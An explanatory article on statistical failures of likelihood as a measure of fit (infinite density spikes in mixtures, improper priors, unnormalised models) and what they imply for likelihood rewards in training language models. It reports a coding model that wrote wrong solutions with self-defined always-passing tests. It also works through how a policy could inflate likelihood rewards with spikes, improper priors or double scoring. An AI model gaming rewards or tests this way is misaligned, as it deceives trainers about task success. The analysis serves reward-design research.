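# When likelihood-based rewards are unbounded, and what statisticians did about it

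## Likelihood as a measure of fit and as a reward

A likelihood is the probability that a statistical model gives to observed data. A model that makes the data fairly probable fits better than one that makes them nearly impossible, so statisticians have long fitted models by searching for the highest likelihood. More recently, AI researchers have used likelihoods as rewards. They train language models by trial and error, which requires a score for every attempt, and a likelihood can serve as that score. But statisticians know of several situations in which a likelihood rises without limit or stops measuring fit, and they have worked out remedies. To the extent that this knowledge carries over to rewards, the known failures might predict how trained models will exploit them, and the remedies might make the rewards better.

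### Probability and density

Two tosses of a fair coin have four possible results, each with probability 0.25. The four probabilities add up to 1, and no single result can have a probability above 1.

The length of a steel rod can take any value in a continuous range, so the chance of any one exact value is zero, and a model can only spread its probability over the range. Density is probability per unit of measurement, and multiplying it by the width of a narrow interval gives the chance of landing in that interval. If the model is a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 1 metre with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, its density at the centre is about 399 per metre. The chance of landing in an interval there that is 0.1 millimetres (0.0001 metres) wide is 399 × 0.0001, or about 4%. The density can be far above 1 because the curve is narrow, and the total area under it is still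 1.

If we record the same rod in millimetres, the density at the centre becomes 0.399 per millimetre. Its natural logarithm drops from 5.99 to −0.92, a shift of 6.9, which is the logarithm of 1,000. Natural-log scores are measured in nats, and one nat is a factor of about 2.72 in likelihood. With a hundred rods, the change of unit lowers the total log-likelihood by about 690 nats, though the model is no better or worse.

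The shift does not change the rankings, provided that every model uses the same unit. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat two scores as equivalent if they differ only by a term that depends on the outcome and not on the forecast, and a change of unit adds such a term. But the sign of a log density and its distance from zero have no meaning, because both depend on the unit, so a pass mark of zero for continuous data is arbitrary.

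### Likelihood, maximised and averaged

To get a likelihood, hold the data fixed and let the model vary. Suppose both tosses came up heads. A coin with heads probability *p* gives that result probability *p*², which is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.09 for a coin with *p* = 0.3. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the *p* with the highest value, which here is 1: a coin that can never land tails. Two tosses are thin evidence for that. (Seven heads in ten tosses would give 0.7, which is easier to believe.)

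For independent observations the probabilities multiply, so statisticians usually take logarithms and add. The log score is the logarithm of the probability or density that a forecast gave to what happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace it to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good and treat scores of this kind as rewards that a forecaster wishes to maximise. The idea of likelihood as a reward is therefore much older than language models. Maximum likelihood is the special case in which the forecaster is a model and the statistician chooses its parameters to maximise the average log score.

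A Bayesian statistician averages the likelihood over a prior, which is a probability distribution over the unknown parameters, instead of picking one *p*. This average is called the marginal likelihood, and Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, write it as an integral of the likelihood over the prior. With a uniform prior on *p*, the marginal likelihood is 1/3 for two heads, 1/3 for two tails, and 1/6 for each of the two mixed orders.

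Those four numbers add up to 1, so the marginal likelihood is a probability distribution over the possible data sets. The maximised likelihoods are not a probability distribution, because they add up to 2.5: 1 for two heads, 1 for two tails and 1/4 for each mixed order. Their sum exceeds 1 because the fitter chose the coin after looking at the tosses. The sum over all possible data sets (or integral, for continuous data) is called the total mass, and it is exactly 1 for any probability model.

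### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces outputs, a reward function gives each output a number, and training makes high-scoring outputs more frequent. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes the one-step version often used for language models, in which the policy writes a response to a question, receives a reward for it, and is trained to increase the expected reward. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) gives the formula for the usual update, which subtracts a baseline from each output's reward and raises or lowers the output's log-probability in proportion to the difference.

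When likelihood is used as a reward, its size matters as well as its rank. A statistician choosing between two models only needs to know which has the higher likelihood. In reinforcement learning, one output with a reward of 1,000 changes the policy far more than a dozen outputs with a reward of 1 each, unless the trainer rescales or clips the rewards.

The reward is nearly always a stand-in for the true objective. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish this objective, which nobody can observe directly, from the proxy reward used in training. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts the policy towards outputs that score well on the proxy but do worse on the true objective. In one experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on coding tasks learned to write a wrong solution and define its own test function that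 always passed. This earned the same maximum reward as a correct program, and the model did it in 49.8% of its responses under the prompt used in training.

### Why a likelihood makes an attractive reward

One practical advantage of log-likelihood as a reward is that it varies by degrees, so it carries more information than a pass-or-fail reward. For this reason, *GeneralThinker* (2026) adds a reward for the log-probability that a model gives to a known correct answer after its own reasoning. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, 2026) uses likelihood in a way closer to statistics. A language model writes probabilistic programs, which define a statistical model and report the likelihood of data under it, and the reward is the log marginal likelihood.

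The deeper attraction is a piece of mathematics. Write *h* for the true distribution of the data and *q* for the model's. Draw fresh data *y* from *h*, score the model on them, and average:

average of log *q*(*y*) = average of log *h*(*y*) − KL(*h*‖*q*)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, defined as the average of log(*h*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)) over data from *h*. The identity follows from averaging both sides of log *q* = log *h* − log(*h*/*q*) over the same data. The first term on the right is the same for every model, so the expected score rises only when the KL divergence falls. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when *q* matches *h*, so the expected score is highest when the model matches the true distribution.

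If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a model that gives heads a probability of *p* = 0.7 has an expected log score of −0.611 nats per toss, the highest possible. A model with *p* = 0.5 scores −0.693, and one with *p* = 0.9 scores −0.765. Statisticians call a score strictly proper when, as here, the true probabilities are the unique best forecast. This is close to ideal for a reward designer, because the model that maximizes the proxy also achieves the goal of matching the data's distribution.

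The identity is only as good as its conditions, however, and every one of them can fail.

*The total mass must be 1.* The proof that the KL divergence cannot be negative relies on this property of *q*. If a model's reported likelihoods sum to *M* instead, its expected score changes by log *M* compared with the same model properly scaled. Doubling every likelihood adds 0.69 nats per data set without improving the fit.

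*The data must be new to whoever wrote the model.* The example of the coin model fitted after the toss shows why. In the formal protocol of Karwowski and colleagues, a trusted evaluator chooses the variables the program must model, then scores the program on held-out data that its author has not seen. But the reward in their main training experiment was the log marginal likelihood on the training split, so the identity describes their protocol better than it describes that experiment.

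*The integrals must be well defined.* Karwowski and colleagues require the average absolute value of log *h* to be finite, because otherwise the identity may subtract one infinity from another. The KL term can still be infinite, for example when a model gives probability zero to something that does occur. The expected score is then minus infinity, as it should be.

A further assumption is that the truth has a density on the same scale as the model. Real measurements often take a limited set of exact values, because of rounding or because the quantity comes in steps. A forecaster who may still report a density over a continuous range can then raise the score by concentrating density on those values. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a forecasting challenge at a workshop in Southampton in April 2005. Scoring forecasts on unseen data doesn't prevent it, because the same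 few values recur in the new data.

### How the reward can fail

The failures differ in kind, and it helps to have them side by side before looking at any of them closely:

- A properly normalised model of continuous data can narrow part of itself onto a single data point, and its density there goes to infinity.
- A program can report a score that is not a density of anything, which Karwowski and colleagues call likelihood hacking.
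- When a classifier can split the data perfectly, the likelihood keeps creeping upwards as the parameters grow, so the best value lies at infinity even though the likelihood itself stays below a finite ceiling.
- The logarithm of a probability falls towards minus infinity as the probability nears zero, so a single confident mistake can outweigh a thousand good answers.

Density can be infinite only for continuous data. Coin tosses, words and tokens are discrete, so each outcome has a probability of at most 1 and a log-probability of at most 0. A language model's log-probability for a reference answer is therefore bounded above, and any problem with it must have a cause other than infinite density. The bound also provides an easy check, because a reward above 0 can't be the log of a probability. Karwowski and colleagues had programs model three yes-or-no outcomes and saw some rewards between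 +7 and +20 nats.

### Unbounded likelihoods and singular models

The word "singular" has a different meaning in singular learning theory, a branch of machine learning theory. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameter values always give different distributions and if its Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the distribution responds to small changes in the parameters, is positive definite throughout. Every other model is singular, including neural networks and mixtures of normal distributions. The problem with a singular model is that the data cannot identify its parameters.

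Drton and Plummer give an example of a singular model whose likelihood has an upper limit. They mix two bell curves, both with a standard deviation fixed at 1, and fit the mixture to data from a single bell curve. The model is singular because the mixing weight can be anything if the two centres coincide, and a curve's centre can be anything if its weight is zero. Its likelihood still has an upper limit because its density never exceeds 0.399. In contrast, one bell curve with unknown centre and spread is a regular model, but given a single observation its likelihood has no upper limit, because it keeps growing as the spread shrinks if the centre is on the observation.

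Singularity does change the marginal likelihood. In a regular model with *d* parameters and *n* observations, the log marginal likelihood is lower than the maximised log-likelihood by about (*d*/2) log *n*, which acts as a penalty for flexibility. Drton and Plummer simulated their three-parameter mixture and plotted twice the log marginal likelihood, measured against the likelihood of the true distribution, against log *n*. When the data came from two bell curves, the slope was −2.98, close to the −3 that the parameter count implies. When the data came from one, it was −1.62, close to the −1.5 that Watanabe's theory gives. The penalty in the second case is therefore roughly half what the parameter count suggests. This does not make a reward unbounded, but it could matter to anyone who relies on marginal likelihood to keep models simple.

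Drton and Plummer use both meanings in the same paper, which adds to the confusion. For mixtures with unknown spreads, their software imposes a minimum variance to avoid "the well-known singularities in the likelihood surfaces", by which they mean the infinite spikes. Watanabe's theory doesn't cover these spikes, because its theorems assume a closed and bounded set of parameters on which the logarithms of density ratios stay well behaved.

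## Infinite density at a data point: the Gaussian mixture and its relatives

A Gaussian mixture treats data as a blend of several bell curves, each with its own centre, spread and share of the observations. Karl Pearson applied one to measurements of crabs in 1894, and geneticists now use them to look for stretches of DNA that affect measurable traits. The model's likelihood, however, has no maximum. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2007), in *Inference for Normal Mixtures in Mean and Variance*, credit this observation to Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1956) and Day (1969), and point out that it holds at every sample size, so more data does not help. Hathaway (1985), in *A Constrained Formulation of Maximum-Likelihood Estimation for Normal Mixture Distributions*, calls the fitting problem "ill-posed".

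### Five points and a spike

Take five observations: 0.5, −1.2, −0.3, 1.1 and 1.9. Model them as an equal mixture of two bell curves. The broad one has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other sits exactly on the first observation, 0.5, and has a standard deviation *s* that we are free to choose. Writing N(*x*; centre, variance) for the height of a bell curve at *x*, the density is

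½ N(*x*; 0, 1) + ½ N(*x*; 0.5, *s*²)

Each half has an area of ½ whatever *s* is, so the total is always 1 and this is a valid probability model. A bell curve's height at its centre is 0.399/*s*, so the density at the first observation is 0.176 (from the broad curve) plus 0.199/*s*. The second term grows without limit as *s* approaches 0.

| *s* | Log density at the first point | Sum over the other four | Total log-likelihood |
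|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −6.5 | −7.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | −9.6 | −8.8 |
| 0.01 | 3.0 | −9.6 | −6.6 |
| 0.001 | 5.3 | −9.6 | −4.3 |

The first cut in *s* makes the fit worse, because the second curve stops covering the other four points. After that, their total log-likelihood stays at −9.6 however narrow the spike becomes, because the broad curve still contributes half its density at each of them. The first point gains 2.23 nats from the cut to 0.01 and 2.29 from the cut to 0.001. The gain per tenfold cut approaches 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10, so the log-likelihood of the whole sample grows without bound as *s* approaches zero.

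The best single bell curve for these five points is centred at 0.4 with a standard deviation of 1.08, and its log-likelihood is −7.5. The mixture with *s* = 0.01 already has a higher log-likelihood, even though it captures nothing about the data except the location of one point.

With any fixed weight above zero on the spike, the likelihood is still unbounded, but a smaller weight means the spike must be narrower before the likelihood climbs. Suppose the spike gets a weight of one in a million and the broad curve gets the rest. The density at the first point is now about 0.35 plus 0.0000004/*s*, so a width of 0.001 brings almost no benefit, but a width of 10⁻⁹ raises the total to −0.9. A fitter who can also choose the weights doesn't need such a narrow spike, because they can give it more weight.

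A weight that shrinks along with *s* would work. Lember, Kangro and Kuljus (2025), in *Strong consistency of pseudo-likelihood parameter estimator for univariate Gaussian mixture models*, take such weights from a separate, smooth estimate of the density. A very narrow curve matches a smooth estimate poorly, so it receives hardly any weight, and they show that the resulting score is bounded.

### When one bell curve is safe

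The likelihood of a single bell curve fitted to the same five points can't grow without bound in this way. If we centre the curve on 0.5 and narrow it, there is no second, broad curve to cover the other four points. Their log densities contain the term −(distance)²/(2*s*²), which falls much faster than −log *s* rises. At *s* = 0.1 the total log-likelihood is −286, and at *s* = 0.01 it is −29,232.

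The likelihood of a single Gaussian is bounded only if the data contain at least two different values. If all five observations were 0.5, the curve could narrow around that value, and the log-likelihood would rise by 2.3 nats per observation with every tenfold cut in the standard deviation.

Repeated values also cause problems in practice for mixtures. Narrowing a spike on a value that occurs three times raises the log-likelihood three times as much as narrowing one on a value that occurs once. Archambeau, Lee and Verleysen (2003), in *On Convergence Problems of the EM Algorithm for Finite Gaussian Mixtures*, traced numerical failures in fitting to outliers and repeated samples, and explained both by isolation. A component that contains only an outlier or a set of duplicates has no other points to keep it wide, so its width goes to zero.

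As Lember and colleagues note, a mixture's likelihood also stays bounded if all its curves must share one spread, because one curve can't narrow to a spike while another stays broad.

### More dimensions, and other curves

With two measurements per observation, a bell curve becomes a hill with elliptical contours, and a covariance matrix sets its shape. The height at the top is proportional to one over the product of the widths along the ellipse's two axes. If one width shrinks to zero while the other stays fixed, the height goes to infinity and the hill becomes a thin ridge along a line.

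In the plane, a component can also flatten into a ridge along the line through any two data points, which raises the density at both. In three dimensions it can flatten onto a plane through three points, and in *d* dimensions onto a hyperplane through *d* points. Each tenfold cut in width adds about 2.3 × *d* nats to the log-likelihood, whether the component shrinks in all *d* directions onto one point or flattens in one direction onto *d* points.

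Coretto and Hennig (2024), in *Consistency for Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Clustering*, show that the problem affects mixtures of any family whose density has elliptical contours and a peak that sharpens as the scale shrinks. This includes both the normal distribution and the Student-*t* distribution with its degrees of freedom held fixed. Heavier tails don't prevent the problem because it arises at the peak.

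The number of points in a cluster matters for the same geometric reason. Biernacki, Castellan and colleagues (2016), in *Pitfalls in Mixtures from the Clustering Angle*, split the likelihood into a sum over every way of assigning the observations to clusters. The terms in which every cluster has at least *d* + 1 members have a finite total with probability 1, so the likelihood can become infinite only through assignments that leave some cluster with *d* members or fewer.

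A component normally can't collapse if it holds more samples than there are dimensions, but missing values weaken that protection. Biernacki and colleagues took 106 samples of breast tissue, each with nine measurements, deleted a tenth of the values at random, and fitted four clusters. One component collapsed even though it held 14 samples, fewer than nine of which were complete. When 30% of the values were missing, every fit collapsed.

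### Why statisticians kept the model

Statisticians mostly kept both maximum likelihood and the mixture, even though the highest likelihood belongs to a useless model. They did so because the likelihood surface also has a lower peak at a sensible model.

In the five-point example, if the centres and weights stay fixed and only *s* varies, the log-likelihood has a local maximum of about −7.5 near *s* = 1.05. It falls to about −9.4 near *s* = 0.2, then rises without bound as *s* approaches zero. A search that starts at *s* = 1 and only moves uphill stops at the sensible local maximum and never reaches the spike.

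With enough data, that local peak is close to the truth. Chen and colleagues cite a 1981 result by Redner showing that, within any closed and bounded set of parameters containing the true ones (and so keeping the spreads away from zero), a best fit exists and converges to the truth as the sample grows. Similarly, Biernacki and colleagues say that one of the points where the likelihood's slope is zero converges to the true parameters, so the practical advice is to run the fitting algorithm and discard any solution whose likelihood is heading for infinity.

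This is a reasonable trade-off, but someone has to discard the degenerate fits. The likelihood may also have several local peaks, some of which describe small groups of points that happen to lie close together. Chen and colleagues add a penalty on small spreads to the objective, while Hathaway restricts which spreads are allowed.

### How quickly a fit falls in

Most people fit mixtures with the EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm, which repeats two steps and never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next. First it computes the probability that each curve produced each observation. Then it recalculates each curve's weight, centre and variance as averages over the observations, weighted by those probabilities.

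When a curve is already narrow and sits almost on top of one observation, the probability that it produced any other observation shrinks like exp(−distance²/(2*v*)), where *v* is the curve's variance. The other observations therefore have almost no weight in its average at the next round, so its variance becomes much smaller, and the effect is even stronger in the round after that.

Biernacki and Chrétien (2003), in *Degeneracy in the maximum likelihood estimation of univariate Gaussian mixtures with EM*, proved that a region of no return surrounds each spike. Once the algorithm enters it, it converges to the spike, and "extremely fast". The later slides by Biernacki and colleagues state the bound: close enough to the spike, the next variance is at most

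(α/*v*) × exp(−β/*v*)

where α and β are positive constants. To get a feeling for the speed, set both constants to 1 and suppose that the bound already applies at *v* = 0.1. The next variance is then at most 0.00045. The one after that is at most about 10⁻⁹⁵³, which a computer's standard 64-bit number can't distinguish from zero.

Starting with large variances does not guarantee that a fit will avoid collapse, because progress far from the spike can be slow and look healthy. In a run shown on the slides, a fit that starts this way changes gradually for dozens of rounds, then collapses between about rounds 77 and 82.

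Biernacki and Chrétien defend the common practice of restarting from a new random position whenever the likelihood diverges, because such runs end quickly and waste little computation. Biernacki and colleagues caution, however, that if the software stops when a variance reaches its numerical tolerance, the tolerance acts as a lower limit on the variance that nobody chose for a statistical reason.

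### A spike as a reward exploit

If the reward is the log-likelihood of some continuous data, and the policy can see these data before it writes its model, it can put a narrow spike of probability density on every point. For the five observations, a mixture of five bell curves with weights of one fifth and widths of 0.001 scores 21.9 nats in total, against −7.5 for a model without such spikes. Each tenfold reduction in the width adds another 11.5 nats.

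Floating-point arithmetic does cap the gain in log-likelihood. The smallest positive number that a standard 64-bit format stores at full precision is about 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, and its natural logarithm is about −708, so a width of that size adds roughly 700 nats per data point. This cap is too high to matter in practice, since five points would add about 3,500 nats.

Capping the reward is a crude fix. Karwowski and colleagues clamped theirs at +20 nats to keep training stable. Five spikes of width 0.001 are enough to reach that cap. A legitimate model of just four of the steel rods described earlier, measured in metres, also reaches it on average, so the clamp doesn't separate the two for continuous data.

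The policy needs to know the data precisely. If the stored value is 0.50003 and the prompt shows 0.5000, a spike of width 10⁻³⁰⁰ at 0.5 misses, and the log density at the true value is hugely negative. The best width for a spike that misses by a distance *e* is *e* itself. With data shown to four decimal places, the miss can be as large as 0.00005, and the log density at the true value is then at most 8.5 nats, before subtracting the penalty for the spike's weight. That is still a large reward for no insight, but it is far below 700 nats.

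Checking that the total mass is 1 does not always catch the spike, because the result depends on how the program refers to the data. A program that centres its curve on whatever data it receives reports a density of 0.399/*s* for every possible data set. Its total mass is therefore infinite, and it counts as likelihood hacking in the sense of Karwowski and colleagues. A program with the centre hard-coded as 0.5 earns exactly the same reward on the training data, but it is a normalised model and passes.

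The safe language that Karwowski and colleagues designed blocks the first program and allows the second. It forbids any use of a data point before the program has scored it, and it guarantees a total mass of 1. But it also permits bell curves and mixtures of them, as any useful modelling language must, and these have a total mass of 1 at every positive width, so the guarantee does not rule out narrow spikes. Their protocol guards against such spikes by scoring on held-out data. In their main training experiment, a spike would not have raised the reward because the outcomes were yes-or-no.

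Averaging over a prior does not fix the problem either. A marginal likelihood is hard to inflate when someone else has fixed the prior, because that prior gives little weight to very narrow curves. But a policy that writes the whole program also writes the prior, and can concentrate it on a very narrow curve centered at a data point.

The defences statisticians use with the mixture do not work as well for a policy trained on a likelihood reward. The valley in the five-point example protects a fitting algorithm that starts from sensible values and moves in small steps. A policy writes a complete program each time, so it can go from a width of 1 to a width of 10⁻¹⁰ in a single attempt without passing through the valley. A statistician who sees a variance of 10⁻³⁰⁰ discards the fit and restarts, but training on a bare log-likelihood reward makes programs with such tiny variances more frequent.

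### An agent that makes its own data

With a single bell curve, the likelihood was bounded because the data had more than one distinct value. That condition can fail if whoever collects the reward also produces the data, since they can make every value the same.

Surprise-minimising reinforcement learning (SMiRL) is a method with exactly this structure. The agent keeps a record of the states it has been in, fits a distribution to them, and receives a reward for reaching states that the distribution makes probable. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applies it to energy pricing, where a state is a day's electricity consumption, hour by hour, and each hour has its own bell curve. The reward for a state is

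−Σ [log σᵢ + (*x*ᵢ − μᵢ)²/(2σᵢ²)]

where *x*ᵢ is the consumption in hour *i*, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that hour in the record. This is the log density without its constant term.

The first part of the reward rises as the spread shrinks, and the second is highest when the agent returns to its average state. The agent can shrink the spread by repeating itself. Suppose that its first 100 states have a standard deviation of 1, and that it then stays at their average. After 900 motionless steps, the fitted variance is 0.1 and each further step earns 1.15 nats per dimension. After 9,900, the variance is 0.01 and each step earns 2.30. The reward has no upper limit, but it grows only with the logarithm of the time spent standing still, far more slowly than when a policy can shrink a width directly by adding zeros after the decimal point.

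The formula sets no minimum for σᵢ, so it breaks down when the record never varies, including when it contains only one state, because the spread is then zero. A working implementation therefore needs some guard, which determines the maximum reward for staying perfectly still. That maximum is 4.6 nats per dimension per step with a minimum standard deviation of 0.01, and 13.8 with a minimum of one in a million.

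Whether standing still counts as an exploit depends on the environment. SMiRL is meant for environments that keep disturbing the agent, where staying in familiar states takes skill. Agents trained this way have learned to play Tetris and to keep a simulated humanoid on its feet. In a quiet environment, the same objective rewards doing nothing. Adding a task reward, as the energy-pricing work does, encourages the agent to act. But if the task reward is bounded and the weights are fixed, a sufficiently regular history would eventually make the surprise term larger than the task reward, unless a floor limits it first.

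## Scores that are not probabilities: improper priors and unnormalised models

A spike can make a likelihood unbounded even when the model's total mass is 1. Other models have likelihoods that don't add up to 1, so their scores are not probabilities or densities. Statisticians know this problem mainly from choosing priors. Language models that write probabilistic programs can cause it more directly.

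### A prior with no total

Suppose we take one measurement *y* from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and unknown centre θ. A statistician who has no idea where θ lies may give every value on the real line the same prior height *c*. The area under this prior is infinite for any positive *c*, so no choice of *c* makes it a probability distribution. Statisticians call such a prior improper. The marginal likelihood is

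∫ N(*y*; θ, 1) × *c* dθ = *c*

because a bell curve has an area of 1 whether we view it as a function of *y* or of θ. The result is the same for *y* = 3 and for *y* = 3 million. The log score is log *c*, and the modeller chooses *c*.

The constant does not affect estimates of θ. The posterior (the distribution of θ given the data) is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the marginal likelihood, so *c* cancels and leaves a bell curve centred on *y*. Martino and Llorente (2026), in *A note on the area under the likelihood and the fake evidence*, therefore allow improper priors for estimation, as long as the integral without *c* is finite, but not for computing marginal likelihoods. They call the integral without *c* a "fake evidence", since "evidence" is another name for the marginal likelihood.

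*On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* (Llorente, Martino and colleagues, 2022) gives an upper bound on the marginal likelihood under a proper prior. This marginal likelihood is a weighted average of likelihood values, so it can't exceed the largest of them. For our single measurement, the largest is 0.399, or −0.92 nats, at the best-fitting θ. A flat prior with *c* = 1 gives a score of 0 nats, and one with *c* = 1,000 gives 6.9. Both scores exceed the bound, so neither can be a weighted average of likelihood values.

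The constant cancels when the models being compared share the same flat prior. Suppose two measurements differ by 1, and we want to know whether the bell curve's standard deviation is 1 or 2. With a flat prior of height *c* on the centre in both cases, the marginal likelihoods are 0.220*c* and 0.132*c*, so their ratio is 1.66 whatever *c* is. Martino and Llorente accept improper priors for this kind of comparison, where we are tuning a setting within one family of models. But when each model has its own prior, nothing guarantees that *c* is the same in both.

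### Wide priors and model comparison

Statisticians compare two models by the ratio of their marginal likelihoods, which they call the Bayes factor. If both models have improper priors, the Bayes factor contains the ratio of two arbitrary constants and is therefore undefined, as *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) points out. (Some other scoring rules ignore such constants.)

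The obvious repair, a very wide but proper prior, makes the marginal likelihood depend on the width chosen. If θ is uniform over an interval of width *W* that comfortably contains *y*, the marginal likelihood is about 1/*W*. Each tenfold widening lowers the log marginal likelihood by 2.3 nats but barely changes the posterior. As *W* grows, the marginal likelihood goes to zero, not to *c*, the value the flat prior gives.

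This can reverse a conclusion. Suppose that one model fixes θ at 0, while its rival gives θ a bell-curve prior with centre 0 and variance *n*. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, gives the Bayes factor in favour of the fixed value as

√(1 + *n*) × exp(−*n y*² / (2(1 + *n*)))

When *y* = 3, three standard deviations from 0, the comparison favours the rival by 8.6 to 1 if the prior standard deviation is 10. With the same measurement, the two models are nearly level at a prior standard deviation of 100, and at 1,000 the comparison favours the fixed value by 11 to 1. The exponential part can never fall below exp(−*y*²/2), while the square root grows without limit as the prior widens, so a wide enough prior will favour the fixed value whatever the observation.

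The result is usually named after Bartlett, Jeffreys and Lindley. Lindley's 1957 version keeps the prior fixed and lets the sample grow. With 16,818 observations, a test can reject a hypothesis at the usual 5% level while a Bayesian who began at even odds is still 95% sure that the hypothesis is true. Bartlett replied in the same year that the answer depends on how diffuse the prior is. According to *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (2010), two Bayesians could disagree strongly once one applies his correction.

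Statisticians still disagree about whether this is a defect. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) calls the preference for the fixed value unjustified and asks for carefully calibrated priors. Robert finds nothing paradoxical in it, arguing that someone who is completely undecided about θ under the rival model has no grounds for choosing that model over a definite value. His argument is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't help the many users who choose a wide prior out of caution and don't realise that it counts against their own model.

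The effect of widening a prior also depends on its shape. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) considers a prior that gives equal probability to every order of magnitude between a lower limit *a* and an upper limit *b*. Its normalising constant is log(*b*/*a*), so raising *b*/*a* from a thousand to a million only halves the marginal likelihood, as long as the data favour a value well inside the range. With a uniform prior, the same change would reduce the marginal likelihood by a factor of about a thousand.

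A policy rewarded with the log marginal likelihood loses reward when it makes a proper prior too wide, so training should discourage that mistake. But if the policy can write an improper prior and set its height, it can obtain any reward. In the example with *y* = 3, no proper prior can make the rival model more than 90 times as good as the fixed value. A flat prior with *c* = 1 makes it look 226 times as good, and *c* = 10 makes it look 2,260 times as good.

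### Samplers that give no warning

Sometimes an improper prior leaves even the posterior undefined, because the integral is infinite whatever the value of *c*. *The Effect of Improper Priors on Gibbs Sampling* (Hobert and Casella, 1996) showed that software often doesn't fail when this happens.

A Gibbs sampler explores a posterior by repeatedly drawing one unknown at a time, given the current values of all the others. It can run as long as these conditional distributions are proper, even if no joint distribution exists. For example, the function exp(−*xy*), for positive *x* and *y*, gives an exponential distribution for *x* when *y* is fixed, and for *y* when *x* is fixed. A sampler can alternate between the two indefinitely. But the integral of exp(−*xy*) over both variables is infinite, so there is no joint distribution for the draws to converge to.

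Hobert and Casella then tried a model that people use in practice. It treats each measurement as the sum of an overall mean, a group effect and noise, and puts a standard improper prior on the variances of the group effect and the noise. They simulated seven groups of five measurements and ran the sampler for 15,000 rounds, far more than the few hundred that users typically allowed for it to settle, before collecting 1,000 draws. The histograms of both variances looked reasonable, even though the posterior does not exist.

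The infinite mass in this model lies near a group variance of zero. Hobert and Casella started the sampler at a variance of 10⁻⁵⁰, and after 20,000 rounds the variance had drifted to about 10⁻¹²². By the end of a million rounds it had returned to sensible values, so an analyst who looked only at the end of the run would not have noticed the problem.

Hobert and Casella name two earlier publications, a 1990 paper on Gibbs sampling and a 1993 analysis of animal-breeding data, that plotted plausible curves for posteriors that don't exist. The animal breeders knew that their posterior was improper, but they ran the sampler and saw no sign of trouble. A year later they recommended flat priors on the variances instead, on the grounds that these give a proper posterior. Hobert and Casella showed that flat priors also fail when there are three groups of equal size. They had also tried diagnostics,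 which mostly worked when the sampler was already visibly misbehaving. They advised using proper priors or proving that the posterior exists before running the sampler.

Sampling can still work with improper priors. Román and Hobert (2012), in *Convergence analysis of the Gibbs sampler for Bayesian general linear mixed models*, found an easily checked condition under which the sampler converges well enough to give valid standard errors. This condition is only slightly stricter than the one needed for the posterior to exist.

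A reward estimated by simulation has the same problem. A finite number of draws with finite weights gives a finite estimate even if the true marginal likelihood is infinite, so a program may run without errors and return a plausible score yet have no valid likelihood.

Karwowski and colleagues include improper priors among the constructs that inflate scores, and write that human scientists "would never employ such constructs". This is overstated, since they also report that improper priors are common practice among people who write models in Stan, a widely used modelling language. But people rarely choose an improper prior to raise a score.

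### Total mass, case by case

Karwowski and colleagues define likelihood hacking by first fixing which variables count as data. A program hacks the likelihood if its total mass differs from 1 for at least one setting of its other inputs, such as the predictor in a regression. The definition doesn't depend on the reward or on anyone's intention. The flat prior meets it because the total is *c* integrated over the whole real line, which is infinite even if *c* is one in a billion and the reward is only −20.7 nats.

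A program can model three coin flips by drawing the probability of heads uniformly between 0 and 1 and then scoring each flip once. It gives probability 1/4 to three heads, 1/4 to three tails, and 1/12 to each of the six mixed sequences. These eight probabilities add up to 1, so the program is normalised. If the flips are generated this way, its average reward is −1.94 nats, the highest any normalised program can achieve without access to the outcomes.

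| Program | Total mass | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Three flips, honest model | 1 | None |
| The same, plus a constant 9.21 nats | 10,000 | Adds 9.21 |
| Three flips that the program never scores | 8 | Reward is 0 for any flips |
| Three flips of a fair coin, each scored twice | 1/8 | Subtracts 2.08 |
| Bell curve with *s* = 1, observation scored twice | 0.28 | Subtracts 0.92 at the centre |
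| Bell curve with *s* = 0.1, observation scored twice | 2.8 | Adds 1.38 at the centre |
| Flat prior of height *c* | Infinite | Reward is log *c* |

In the crudest case, a constant bonus of 9.21 nats multiplies the likelihood of each of the eight outcomes, and therefore the total mass, by about 10,000.

Scoring an observation twice squares its density. For a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, the area under the squared curve is 1/(2*s*√π), which is above 1 only when *s* is below 0.28. So a total mass other than 1 does not necessarily raise the reward. Double scoring never raises the reward for coin flips, because the square of a probability is at most the probability.

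Even a mass above 1 doesn't guarantee a higher average reward. If the data really come from the bell curve, double scoring raises the average reward only when the average log density is positive, which requires *s* to be below 0.24. Between 0.24 and 0.28, the mass exceeds 1 but the average reward falls. The effect also depends on the unit of measurement. For the steel rods with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, double scoring adds 6 nats at the centre of the curve if we record lengths in metres, but subtracts 0.9 if we use millimetres. Training a policy on this reward would tend to keep only the versions that increase it.

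A ceiling on the reward can't replace the mass check. A program that never scores the flips reports a likelihood of 1 whatever happens, so its log score is 0. That beats the honest model's −1.94 without exceeding 0, the upper limit for the log of any probability. Only the mass check detects the problem, because the likelihoods of all eight outcomes sum to 8 instead of 1.

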